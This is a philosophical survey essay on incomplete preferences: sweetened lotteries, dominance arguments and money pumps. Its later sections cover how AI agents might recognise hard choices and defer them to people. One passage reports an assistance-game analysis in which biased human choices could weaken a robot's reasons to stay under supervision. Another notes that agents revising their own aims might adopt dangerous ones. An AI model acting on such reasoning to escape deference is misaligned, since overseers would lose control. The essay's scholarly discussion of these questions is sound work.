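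As the number of gaps grows, unfaithful completions soon outnumber faithful ones. A scale from 0 to 10 allows seven such pairs, from (10, 6) and (6, 10) down to (4, 0) and (0, 4). Filling the seven gaps one at a time can produce any of 128 strict completions, but only two of them match a single weight. Choosing a weight first and deriving every verdict from it rules out the other 126. It also prevents M from ranking above both A and B, which could happen if the gaps were filled one at a time.

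## Lotteries and sequences of choices as tests of the readings

A person who leaves two prizes unranked may still have to choose between gambles that offer them. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes preferences that are "insensitive to mild sweetening". Someone with such preferences prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B, between A and B+, or between A+ and B.

The careers scored on pay and interest fit this pattern. A scores (8, 4), B scores (4, 8), and A+ and B+ score 0.2 higher than A and B on both measures. Suppose someone must choose one of two lotteries before a fair coin toss decides which career they get.

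| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

If the coin lands heads, the plain lottery gives A and the sweetened one gives B+. If it lands tails, they give B and A+. Both pairs are gaps, so however the coin lands, the sweetened lottery's prize won't be better than the plain one's. Yet the sweetened lottery seems better, because it offers the same even chances of the same two careers, each slightly improved.

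### Every completion favours the sweetened lottery

Suppose someone completes their ordering and gives each career a utility, u, that respects the settled comparisons. Then u(A+) is greater than u(A), and u(B+) is greater than u(B). The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

- Plain: ½u(A) + ½u(B)
- Sweetened: ½u(B+) + ½u(A+)

The sweetened lottery's expected utility exceeds the plain lottery's by ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)]. Both bracketed differences are positive, so the sweetened lottery has the higher expected utility however u ranks A against B, even if u matches no admissible weight. With our scores, the plain lottery is worth 6 at every weight and the sweetened one 6.2.

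Hare cautiously favours a rule he calls prospectism, which permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one utility function compatible with the person's preferences. The plain lottery doesn't have the highest expected utility on any such function, so the person has to take the sweetened one.

The rule is fragile because it doesn't limit how strongly a utility function may favour A over B. If the coin is even slightly biased towards heads, a function that favours A strongly enough will favour the plain lottery. Nissan-Rozen made this objection in 2015. Limiting the weights avoids the problem when the bias is small. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the sweetened lottery wins at every weight as long as the chance of heads is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. If the chance of heads is outside that range, there is a gap between the two lotteries themselves.

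Ralf Bader reaches Hare's verdict without utilities. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), he argues that we should use stochastic dominance even when some prizes are not comparable. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some prize it gives a higher chance. Here both lotteries give an even chance of something at least as good as A, but only the sweetened one gives any chance of something as good as A+. The same holds for B and B+.

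### Would knowing the result change anything?

Miriam Schoenfield and, separately, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield argued in 2014 that a person may choose either lottery. If you could look at the coin first and saw heads, you wouldn't prefer B+ to A, and if you saw tails, you wouldn't prefer A+ to B. You know in advance that full information would leave you without a preference, so it's hard to see how you could be required to have one now. Schoenfield adds that what ultimately matters is the value we actually get, and the sweetened lottery is certain not to produce more of it.

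Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer that we can't always adopt the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose two bets on a fair coin pay the same prize, one on heads and one on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, but you won't be once you've seen the coin. Or suppose each bet wins £1 or loses £2, and you may also decline to bet. A fully informed person would always prefer one of the bets to declining, yet declining may be the right choice for someone who can't see the coin. Anyone who argues from full information has to explain why a lack of preference should carry over when these other attitudes don't.

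Francis and Gustafsson also explain where the extra value of the sweetened lottery comes from. Their example compares a lawyer's career, which pays better, with a poet's, which is more fulfilling. In our example, the plain lottery gives an average of 6 for pay and 6 for interest, and the sweetened lottery gives 6.2 for each. Before the toss, the sweetened lottery is better on both criteria, so we don't need to weigh one against the other. If we look only at the overall verdict in each state, we find a gap both times and miss that the sweetened lottery gains more pay on tails than it loses on heads.

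Comparing lotteries state by state can also lead in a circle. Consider three gambles with three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble has a better prize than the second in state 1, and there are gaps between their prizes in the other two states. If that were enough to make the first gamble better, the second would be better than the third for the same reason, and the third better than the first. But all three give the same chances of the same careers.

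Ryan Doody's principle of predominance avoids the circle. It permits us to choose an option that does better in some state and worse in none, but doesn't require us to prefer it. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody thinks the usual dominance objection to Hare's rule is too quick, but argues that the rule faces worse trouble. *Hard Choices Made Harder*, his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, presents a few plausible constraints that no decision theory allowing for such gaps can satisfy together.

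The case for the sweetened lottery seems stronger to me. We can explain its advantage in terms of pay and interest, the only two things that matter in the example. The case for permitting either choice relies on a principle of deference that fails for ordinary bets.

### From parity to incomparability

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Rabinowicz asks whether the sweetened lottery is better, rather than what a person may choose. He adds a third lottery, the plain one with its prizes swapped, so that heads gives B and tails gives A. If swapping prizes between equally likely states makes no difference to value, this lottery is as good as the plain one. The sweetened lottery is better than the swapped one because it gives B+ instead of B on heads and A+ instead of A on tails. So it is also better than the plain one.

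Anyone who compares lotteries state by state will reject the swap, so Rabinowicz supports it with his account of parity, on which we may prefer either of two options that are on a par. Suppose a permissible ordering runs A+, A, B+, B. The plain lottery then does better on heads, because A is above B+, and the sweetened lottery does better on tails, because A+ is above B. The step from A+ to B contains the step from A to B+, so the advantage on tails is larger whatever numbers we use to represent the ordering. The same reasoning works for every complete ordering that puts A+ above A and B+ above B. This gives a reason to prefer the sweetened lottery without assuming that people must maximise expected utility.

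A permissible ordering may also have gaps of its own. Rabinowicz thinks that if it is permissible to fill these gaps, the ordering should contain exactly the rankings that all its permissible completions share. They all rank the sweetened lottery higher, so the incomplete ordering does too.

This result depends on his analysis of parity, which is disputed. Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements*, examines the objection that preferring one thing to another involves judging it better. If it does, the permission to prefer either of two items is hard to reconcile with the idea that neither is better.

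Rabinowicz's argument doesn't extend to incomparability, where filling the gap is impermissible. Rabinowicz adapts an example from Bales, Cohen and Handfield in which a person's mother or father will die very painfully, and either death could be made slightly less painful. Perhaps the person ought neither to prefer one death nor to be indifferent between them, in which case there are no permissible completions to appeal to. It still seems that swapping which parent dies on heads and which on tails should make no difference, but it also seems that two lotteries must be incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state. The two principles can't both be right, and Rabinowicz doesn't know which to give up.

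An argument by Francis and Gustafsson helps here, although they state it in terms of rational preference. Let D be an outcome worse than both A and B in every respect, and take four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | D | B | A |
| 3 | B | D | A |
| 4 | B | A | D |

We get each gamble from the one above it by swapping D with either A or B. No step swaps incomparable prizes, so even an incomparabilist should accept that these swaps make the gamble neither better nor worse. If so, gambles 1 and 4 are equally good. Both give D in state 3, so we can ignore that state. Gamble 1 gives A in state 1 and B in state 2, while gamble 4 gives B in state 1 and A in state 2. Swapping A and B therefore makes no difference either, whether or not they are comparable.

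The argument uses transitivity and the sure-thing principle, under which we ignore states where two gambles have the same prize. In the case of the parents, D could be the painful death of both. An incomparabilist who still wants to permit the plain lottery must reject one of these principles, or deny that we may swap a good prize and a terrible one between equally likely states. Giving up Rabinowicz's principle about incomparable outcomes looks much easier to accept.

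All the readings can support choosing the sweetened lottery, but incomparability and Chang's parity do so only with a further principle about lotteries. If the gap is due to ignorance of the correct weight, the sweetened lottery is better whichever weight is correct. On the vagueness reading, it is better on every sharpening and therefore definitely better.

### The dominance argument against gaps

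A similar puzzle arises without any uncertainty. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Katie Steele describes a choice between two transparent boxes of gifts for the twins Pablo and Penelope. One box gives A to Pablo and B to Penelope. The other gives B to Pablo and A to Penelope, plus a dollar for each twin. For each twin, A and B form a gap, but the second box is surely better. Nobody can defend the first box by appealing to full information, because the chooser can already see what each box contains.

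In *Share the Sugar* (2024), since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue against incomparability itself, using several people and a coin toss. Suppose Kim and Lee will each have career A or B.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Kim has A, Lee has B | Kim has B, Lee has A |
| Second | Kim has A+, Lee has A | Both have B |

The argument has four main premises:

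1. **Negative Dominance.** One lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other.
2. **Personal Good.** If a lottery gives someone unambiguously better chances and gives everyone else equally good chances, it is better overall. (This applies only when each person's chance of existing is the same in both lotteries.)
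3. **Incomparability Transmission.** If two outcomes differ only in that one person has life A in the first and life B in the second, and these lives are incomparable for that person, the outcomes are incomparable too.
4. **Small Improvements.** If an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for someone without making it comparable with either of them.

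The argument also assumes that lotteries like these exist. Suppose that A and B are incomparable. By the third premise, the outcome in which both people have A is incomparable with each outcome of the first lottery, and so is the outcome in which both have B. By the fourth, we can choose an improvement for Kim that is small enough to preserve this incomparability. (If only a small worsening works, the argument is much the same.) Neither outcome of the second lottery is then better than either outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance the second lottery isn't better. But it gives Kim an even chance of A+ or B instead of A or B and leaves Lee's chances unchanged, so by Personal Good it is better. This is a contradiction, so if the premises are true, A and B can't be incomparable.

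Tarsney and colleagues think that people who want to keep incomparability should reject Negative Dominance. We can use our scores to show why it fails. Suppose an outcome's value is the sum of its values for Kim and Lee. Both outcomes of the first lottery are then worth 12 at every weight. In the second lottery, the heads outcome is worth more than 12 when the weight is above 0.475, and the tails outcome is worth more than 12 when the weight is below 0.5. So at every admissible weight, at least one outcome of the second lottery is better than both outcomes of the first, but neither is better at all of them.

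Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a weaker principle, which requires only that on every admissible completion, some outcome of the better lottery beats some outcome of the other. This is especially natural on the vagueness reading, because it can be definitely true that one of the outcomes is better without either being definitely better.

An incomparabilist can't explain the pattern this way, because they think every completion is false as a claim about value. But they have another reason to reject Negative Dominance. The middling career M scores 5.9 for both pay and interest and forms a gap with both A and B. A coin toss between A and B gives an average of 6 for both pay and interest. If we care about expected pay and expected interest, the toss is better than M, although neither of its possible results is. Francis and Gustafsson make the same point with a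 job that offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. Someone could prefer it to a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, without preferring it to either package.

The example of M also limits how far an incomparabilist can rely on maximality. M is maximal when the only alternatives are A and B, but not when a person can also toss a coin between them.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence. Roughly, Independence requires that improving one prize in a lottery improves the lottery. Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance, so rejecting it isn't the only way to resolve the conflict. But because Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence and also fails for M, it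 is a weak basis for an argument against gaps. Anyone who rejects it, though, must also reject the view that a person may choose either of Hare's lotteries because of how they compare in each state, since the principle behind that view implies Negative Dominance.

A defender of gaps could reject Personal Good instead. Some egalitarians already do, because it ignores inequality in how people's lives turn out. One might also doubt that a mere chance of a good life benefits anyone. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that neither objection has an obvious connection with gaps.

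They also mention a more general worry about their argument. Comparing the lives of an artist and a banker seems more basic than ranking lotteries over such lives, so if the lives are incomparable, we should expect the principles for lotteries to accommodate that.

### Trading down

Gaps can also cause trouble when an agent makes several choices in a row, as in Broome's puzzle about Sartre's student. Suppose an agent starts with A+ and picks a new admissible weight each time someone offers a trade.

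| Trade offered | Weight picked | Value of what the agent has | Value of what it would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ for B | 0.45 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| B for A | 0.55 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The agent accepts both trades and ends up with A, which is worth 0.2 less than A+ at every weight. Each trade was an improvement at the weight the agent used, and either would have been acceptable as a single arbitrary pick. If the agent picks each weight uniformly at random from the range, it has a 37.5 per cent chance of accepting the first trade and then a 50 per cent chance of accepting the second, so it trades down to A about 19 per cent of the time. With slightly worse versions of both careers on offer, the decline could continue indefinitely.

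Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, because someone could charge the agent for each one. *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (Peterson, 2015) connects this problem to Hare's rule. The agent in our example isn't required to trade down, but nothing in the separate choices prevents it.

We can stop the agent from trading down in three ways.

| Remedy | Effect on the two trades | What the agent needs |
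|---|---|---|
| Fix one completion | At 0.45 it takes B and keeps it; at 0.55 it keeps A+ | A single weight for every choice |
| Follow a plan | It decides in advance to end with either A+ or B | Knowledge of the trades to come |
| Let past choices constrain later ones | It may take B, but may not then take A | A memory of what it gave up |

Fixing a completion is the simplest remedy, since an agent that only trades upwards in a transitive ranking can't end up with something worse than it had before. But an early arbitrary pick then governs every later choice, so an agent that settles on 0.55 must always choose A+ over B, even though B was acceptable.

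A plan is more flexible. Before the first trade, the agent can see that it could end up with A+, B or A, and rule out A because A+ is better. Both remaining plans are acceptable. However, the agent must stick to its plan when the second trade comes, even though there is a gap between B and A. It also needs to know in advance which trades are coming.

An agent without this foresight can follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it must refuse A, whatever weight it picks next. But the rule needs an exception. If the agent foolishly gave up A+ for the dreadful career D and is now offered A, it should take A, because A is far better than D. The rule should therefore apply only when there is a gap between the new option and what the agent has. This exception never matters if the agent can always keep what it has and has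 made no earlier mistake. If A were better than what it has now, A+ would be better too, and the rule would have kept the agent from getting into that position.

The rule makes the right choice depend on the past. Suppose two agents have B, but only one gave up A+ to get it. The rule forbids that agent to take A but allows the other to. The agent that gave up A+ refuses A to avoid a result worse than one it could have had. This may resemble paying attention to sunk costs, but the agent isn't trying to recover a loss.

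A stricter approach is to accept a trade only if it is an improvement at every admissible weight. *Why Not Subagents?* describes two subagents who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. If one subagent uses a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.6, they will keep A+ and refuse B.

This caution prevents trading down, but Hare's lotteries show that it can also leave the agent with a worse lottery. Suppose a fair coin toss will give the agent either A and an offer to swap it for B+, or B and an offer to swap it for A+. The subagents disagree about both swaps, so they refuse whichever one is offered. Before the toss, this policy amounts to choosing the plain lottery between A and B. If they planned to accept either offer, they would get the sweetened lottery between A+ and B+, which is better on both subagents' weights. The rule about past choices doesn't guarantee this result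 either, because it permits the agent to refuse both offers. An agent that can make plans therefore has an advantage over one that only avoids trading down.

A plan or a rule about past choices prevents the loss while leaving A+ and B unranked, so none of these remedies shows that the gap was unreal. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley similarly uses a puzzle about a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over time. To conclude that rational preferences must be complete, we would have to assume that an agent choosing between B and A may ignore that it gave up A+. Francis and Gustafsson note that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

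The success of a fixed completion also doesn't show that it ranks the careers correctly. An agent that always uses a weight of 0.45 and one that always uses 0.55 are equally safe from trading down, but they disagree about whether B is better than A+. Even the completion A, B, B−, A−, which no single weight supports, would protect an agent that used it consistently.

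## AI systems that must recognise gaps and decide who fills them

An agent that always gives pay a weight of 0.45 won't trade an option for a worse one, but its scores don't show that a person might have hesitated between careers A and B. Its users may want to know, because they might prefer to make that choice themselves. Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify gaps. Even if they could, they couldn't resolve the gaps as people sometimes do, by deliberating until they prefer one option.

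### What scores, Pareto fronts and entropy miss

Engineers who give an agent several aims usually choose one of two methods. A weighted sum turns the aims into a single score, which leaves no gaps. Pareto optimisation discards an option only if some other option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The remaining options make up the Pareto front.

Two careers that form a gap can both be on the front, but so can two that don't, as Wang points out.

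| Careers, scored on pay and interest | Admissible weights on pay | How they compare | Are both on the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 4) and B (4, 8) | 0.4 to 0.6 | Gap | Yes |
| A (8, 4) and B (4, 8) | Only 0.5 | Equally good | Yes |
| B (4, 8) and a career scoring (2, 9) | 0.4 to 0.6 | B is better | Yes |

Pareto optimisation can't separate these cases because it has no information about how much interest makes up for a loss of pay.

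Another idea is to look for hesitation in a system's output. Entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over the possible answers, so it is higher for a 50–50 split than for 90–10. Wang objects that an even split may come from a gap, a tie or a lack of information. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats an even split between two options as indifference, provided the model has no bias towards the first one listed, so a gap can easily be recorded as a tie. It also counts a choice as perfectly complete if the model gives all its probability to the two options. By that measure, a model that tossed a coin at every gap would have complete preferences.

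### A panel of reward models

As a remedy, Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models that give the aims slightly different weights. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to the members of a jury. If every model scores one option higher, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the two the same, the agent is indifferent. Otherwise, the agent reports a hard choice. Engineers already combine models in "ensembles", but usually by some kind of vote, while Wang's proposal requires unanimity.

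For our careers, two models are enough, one for each end of the range of weights.

| Careers compared | Model with weight 0.4 | Model with weight 0.6 | Agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, by 6.4 to 5.6 | A, by 6.4 to 5.6 | Hard choice |
| A+ and B | B, by 6.4 to 5.8 | A+, by 6.6 to 5.6 | Hard choice |
| A+ and A | A+, by 5.8 to 5.6 | A+, by 6.6 to 6.4 | A+ is better |
| B and (2, 9) | B, by 6.4 to 6.2 | B, by 5.6 to 4.8 | B is better |
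| A and an exact copy of A | Tie | Tie | Equally good |

The panel passes the small-improvement test and correctly handles the pair that Pareto optimisation could not. Each member of the panel is an ordinary optimiser, so the problem seems to come from relying on a single score rather than from optimisation itself.

The panel succeeds only because someone has already chosen the admissible weights. If the engineers had chosen 0.45 and 0.55, adding anything over 0.4, rather than 0.8, to both of A's scores would have closed the gap with B. Whoever sets the range therefore decides which choices the agent treats as hard. Wang presents the panel as a conceptual possibility and doesn't test it.

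Like the models of parity, the panel is compatible with every reading of a gap. Its weights might equally be guesses at one true weight, sharpenings of "better career", or the weights behind two permissible preferences. Wang distinguishes the panel from robust optimisation, a family of methods for choosing well when the correct weights are uncertain, because the panel doesn't assume that a correct weight exists. But this changes only what the weights represent, and the two models would give the same scores.

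The readings do differ when there are more than two options. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for choosing when a person has several utility functions. Suppose the agent can choose A, B or the balanced career M. M is not the best of the three at any weight, but neither A nor B beats it at every weight.

| Rule | Careers it allows | Reading it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any option that no other option beats on every utility function | A, B and M | Incomparability, if being maximal is enough |
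| Allow any option that is best on at least one utility function | A and B | Vagueness, or Rabinowicz's version of parity |

A designer who has to write one of these rules into the agent can't stay neutral between the readings.

### What forced choices hide

A language model's reward model usually learns its scores from people's choices. Wang doubts that choices are a reliable guide when there are gaps. If I go to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, my choice alone doesn't show whether I preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until I came to prefer it.

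Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing people to choose between incomparable options makes them look less than fully rational, because they may choose A today and B tomorrow. In the "assistance game" they analyse, a robot tries to learn what a person wants and can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off. If the person is rational, the robot always stays under their supervision. If the person seems to make mistakes, the robot stays under their supervision only if it also accounts for its own uncertainty about what they want. Forced choices could therefore weaken the robot's reasons to defer, as well as make the reward model less accurate.

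The alternative is to let people keep more than one option. In one of the paper's examples, a person with two utility functions keeps both options when each is better on one function, and drops an option that is worse on both. From 100 such choices, a learning algorithm recovered the shape of both functions. (Choices reveal only the order in which a function ranks the options, so the exact numbers can't be recovered.)

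People may also keep two options because they can't notice the difference between them. The careers example suggests how to tell these cases apart. Someone who can't notice a difference of 0.2 would keep both A and A+, whereas someone torn between pay and interest would keep only A+ of the two.

Forced choices can also distinguish a gap from a tie if the same person makes enough of them. Suppose an annotator picks a new weight uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6 each time. They will choose A over B half the time, A+ over B 62.5 per cent of the time, and A+ over A every time. If each career instead had a single score, with independent random errors, A and B would need the same score because each wins half the time, and A+ would then beat both equally often. A tie therefore can't produce this pattern, so Wang goes too far in claiming that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish a gap from equality.

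But the pattern doesn't show why the weight varies. An annotator who believed in one true weight and kept changing their guess would make the same choices. So would a group of annotators who each had a fixed weight and no gaps, which is why the choices have to come from one person.

Wang also doubts that annotators could label options as incommensurable, because few people know the concept and a small group of experts would be unrepresentative. The small-improvement test partly avoids this problem, since annotators only make ordinary comparisons between A and B, A+ and A, and A+ and B. Many of Messerli and Reuter's participants answered such questions the way philosophers would expect, without any training. However, the test needs several questions for each pair, and their order can influence the answers.

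### Whether language models notice gaps

Language models complicate the claim that AI agents can't identify gaps, because they can produce text that discusses several values and describes a choice as hard. Wang replies that they imitate a decision-maker by predicting text, and that no study has shown them identifying incommensurable options. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the second point, although they test different abilities.

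Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, forced seven open-weight models to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Some of the choices formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues showed that a single ordering with independent random errors couldn't explain such patterns, even when they controlled for the wording and order of the questions. A mixture of several orderings often predicted new choices better.

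Wang's panel would behave this way if a different member answered each question, but a mixture of orderings can also come from ignorance. OLMo 3 7B's answers fitted about five orderings of cities by population, although the true populations give only one, so its changing answers there must reflect errors about a fact. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, though a single ordering may only mean that a model fills every gap the same way.

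Other researchers let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports on 24 models that could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers needed strict rankings, so they left these answers out of the analysis, along with any gaps among them.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and allowed them to toss a coin instead. The models rarely chose the coin, and much less often than people did. Replacing the coin toss with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference to the models' answers.

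Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models became more willing to toss a coin, but over 60 per cent of their coin tosses came where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

How often a model gives a neutral answer thus depends heavily on the task and the model, and is weak evidence of whether it can recognise a gap. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) instead used questions with correct answers. (This is Xiyuan Wang, not the Kangyu Wang who proposed the panel.) They told models how someone ranked individual items, then asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. Suppose one bundle contains the person's first and fourth choices and the other their second and third. The ranking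 doesn't settle which bundle the person would prefer, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and OSS-120B almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. When they could write and run code, they built the same assumption into their programs and so got every undetermined bundle comparison wrong.

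Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models incomplete lists of preferences and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. Claude and Gemini often gave a verdict that nothing in the list supported, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B sometimes missed an answer that followed from a chain of preferences. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini, but led Claude to choose it even when the answer followed from the list.

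These questions test whether a model notices that it lacks information, not whether it recognises that two options are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case. The person might clearly prefer one bundle, and the model just hasn't been told which. Even so, the models filled a gap in someone else's ordering without saying so, and a user would want to know that. Their developers have since released stronger models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

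### Handing the choice back to a person

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues that parity places hard limits on what AI can and should decide. Machine learning relies on an objective function, which reduces a complex problem to a single number. If some options are on a par, no such function can always represent human choices, so a machine that learns our reward function can't guarantee alignment with our values. Goodman's main example is fairness. He thinks some conceptions of it are on a par, so people must commit to one before an AI system can apply it.

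The first part of this argument is now mainly of historical interest, because it works against a single objective function but not against a panel of reward models or a set of learned utility functions, either of which can represent a gap. The second part depends on Chang's theory of commitment. On the vagueness reading, a machine could apply one admissible sharpening of "fair" without anyone committing to it, though we might still want an accountable person to choose the sharpening.

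*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends the idea of parity to choices that affect several groups, and argues that developers shouldn't make these choices on the groups' behalf. That conclusion seems sensible, but it doesn't depend on parity, because two groups can disagree about a policy even if each has a complete ranking of the options.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for us, and proposes that we design them to recognise when options are on a par and then obtain human input. Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang told an Oxford audience in 2025 that predicting how a person would commit is no substitute for the person committing. This follows from Chang's view that a commitment can make an option better. Even if a machine predicts the commitment correctly, the option doesn't rank higher until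 the person commits.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be acceptable, but the child would end up living the life the parents wanted. This is a good reason to let people make their own career choices, and it doesn't depend on parity. Suppose an AI adviser used a weight of 0.55 for a million people torn between A and B. It would recommend A to all of them, though many would have chosen B for themselves.

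Chang's rule against tossing a coin applies only to options on a par, so to follow it the machine would have to know what kind of gap it had found. A disagreement within Wang's panel doesn't show which kind it is. The machine's designers could make it ask a person about every gap, but it would then ask about many that, on Chang's view, a coin could settle.

### The Parity Model

Chang leads a project at Oxford to build systems of this kind. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes it as a one-year initiative that uses simplified "toy" models and is funded by a grant from UKRI, the British research funding body. The team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine. In one application, a recruitment system would flag a hard choice between two candidates and prompt the hiring committee to say which values mattered most. The committee's answer would affect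 both that decision and the algorithm's later behaviour. The team is also developing an app that would use a language model to identify whether a person's choice is hard, take them through the values involved, and prompt them to consider what commitments they might make to resolve it.

Oxford's Faculty of Law reports no results from the project, so it is difficult to judge how well the flags would match the choices people find hard.

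The plan to update the algorithm also fits poorly with Chang's theory. Suppose a person commits to favouring pay and chooses A over B, and the system then narrows its weights to between 0.5 and 0.6. If the person later faces a choice between two worse careers, A−, scoring (7, 3), and B−, scoring (3, 7), A− is at least as good as B− at every remaining weight, so the system would no longer flag the choice. But Chang holds that a commitment doesn't bind us in the future, so the person might have wanted to favour interest this time. Updating makes the choices more consistent, but it turns one commitment into a lasting policy. A system could ask whether the person wants that before it changes its weights.

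### Why robots and their designers can't commit

In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), Laitinen and Sahlgren agreed with Chang that robots can't create reasons by committing, because the robots lack the required will and personal authority. But they doubted that human commitment could solve the problem for an autonomous robot.

Designers could program a robot to choose A over B, but then it wouldn't recognise the choice as hard. It might also face new gaps. For example, if A must beat B, the weights from 0.5 to 0.6 remain, and there is still a gap between A and B+, which scores (4.2, 8.2). B+ is ahead by 6.2 to 6 at a weight of 0.5, and A is ahead by 6.4 to 5.8 at 0.6. Fixing an exact weight would remove every gap of this kind, but it wouldn't answer the more basic objection that designers may have no authority to commit on someone else's behalf. Laitinen and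 Sahlgren compare the designers to people who design a faulty voting machine and so have power over the result, though they haven't cast anyone's vote.

Users do have that authority over their own affairs, but a fully autonomous robot chooses without them. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user at each hard choice, though it would then be less autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren therefore consider a simpler solution, in which the robot treats both options as good enough and tosses a coin.

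They also argue that parity would be unusually hard for machines to learn because it isn't transitive, so the training data would have to record it separately for each pair of items. Wang's panel suggests otherwise, because the gaps between pairs follow from just each career's scores and a few weights. Incomparability isn't transitive either, so parity isn't special in this respect.

### Defer, pick or resolve

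Wang says an agent that has recognised a hard choice could defer to a person, pick an option arbitrarily, or resolve the choice by changing its own objectives until it prefers one option.

He objects to Chang's preference for deferring. He says she doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means or explain why they must recognise hard choices, when we have long let ordinary software make decisions without this ability. He also thinks a theory of practical reasons is unhelpful for judging machines, because current AI systems don't respond to reasons at all. He adds that in many settings, constant questions would defeat the purpose of the machine.

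The careers example gives a sense of how many questions an AI might have to ask. If scores for pay and interest were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10, about 13 per cent of pairs would form gaps. A self-driving car that made ten such comparisons a second would have to consult its passenger more than once a second.

Wang thinks that recognising gaps matters for alignment. Experts might agree on every relevant value and be certain that no exact set of weights is correct. An agent that treated one set as correct would then be misaligned with what they all believed. He adds that we would distrust Sartre's student if the student had found his choice easy, and might distrust a machine for the same reason. The first argument is stronger, since we don't expect a route planner to struggle over its choices. It also shows that an agent that can't stop to ask may use one set of weights, but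 honesty requires its makers not to present the result as the only correct answer.

Arbitrary picking is fast, uses few resources, and may be fairer than always favouring the same side. Wang accepts it for the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for every hard choice. A random pick may weaken an agent's accountability, because it partly cuts the connection between the agent's internal states and its actions. To be held accountable for a hard choice, an AI agent would have to resolve the choice itself. Wang notes that most philosophers seem sceptical about holding AI agents accountable at all. The engineers who programmed the coin toss would still be accountable for using one.

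Letting the agent resolve the choice would require more autonomy than current systems have. Some can adjust their reward models, but only within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. An agent that could revise its aims more freely might adopt dangerous ones, and people would find its decisions harder to explain. Wang leaves open whether the benefits would justify these risks.

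On most readings, an agent would gain little from forming new aims to fill a gap. If the gap is due to ignorance, the agent needs a better estimate. If it is due to vagueness, choosing one sharpening is enough. Chang's parity gives the best case for doing more than picking an option, but on her theory a commitment creates reasons for the person who makes it. Even if a machine could commit itself to interesting work, this wouldn't give its user a reason to become a philosopher.

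Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, rather than on how important or personal the decision is. But structure alone can't settle whether to delegate. A self-driving car and an AI careers adviser may face gaps with the same structure, but only the adviser has time to ask its user, and only that user is choosing how to spend their working life.

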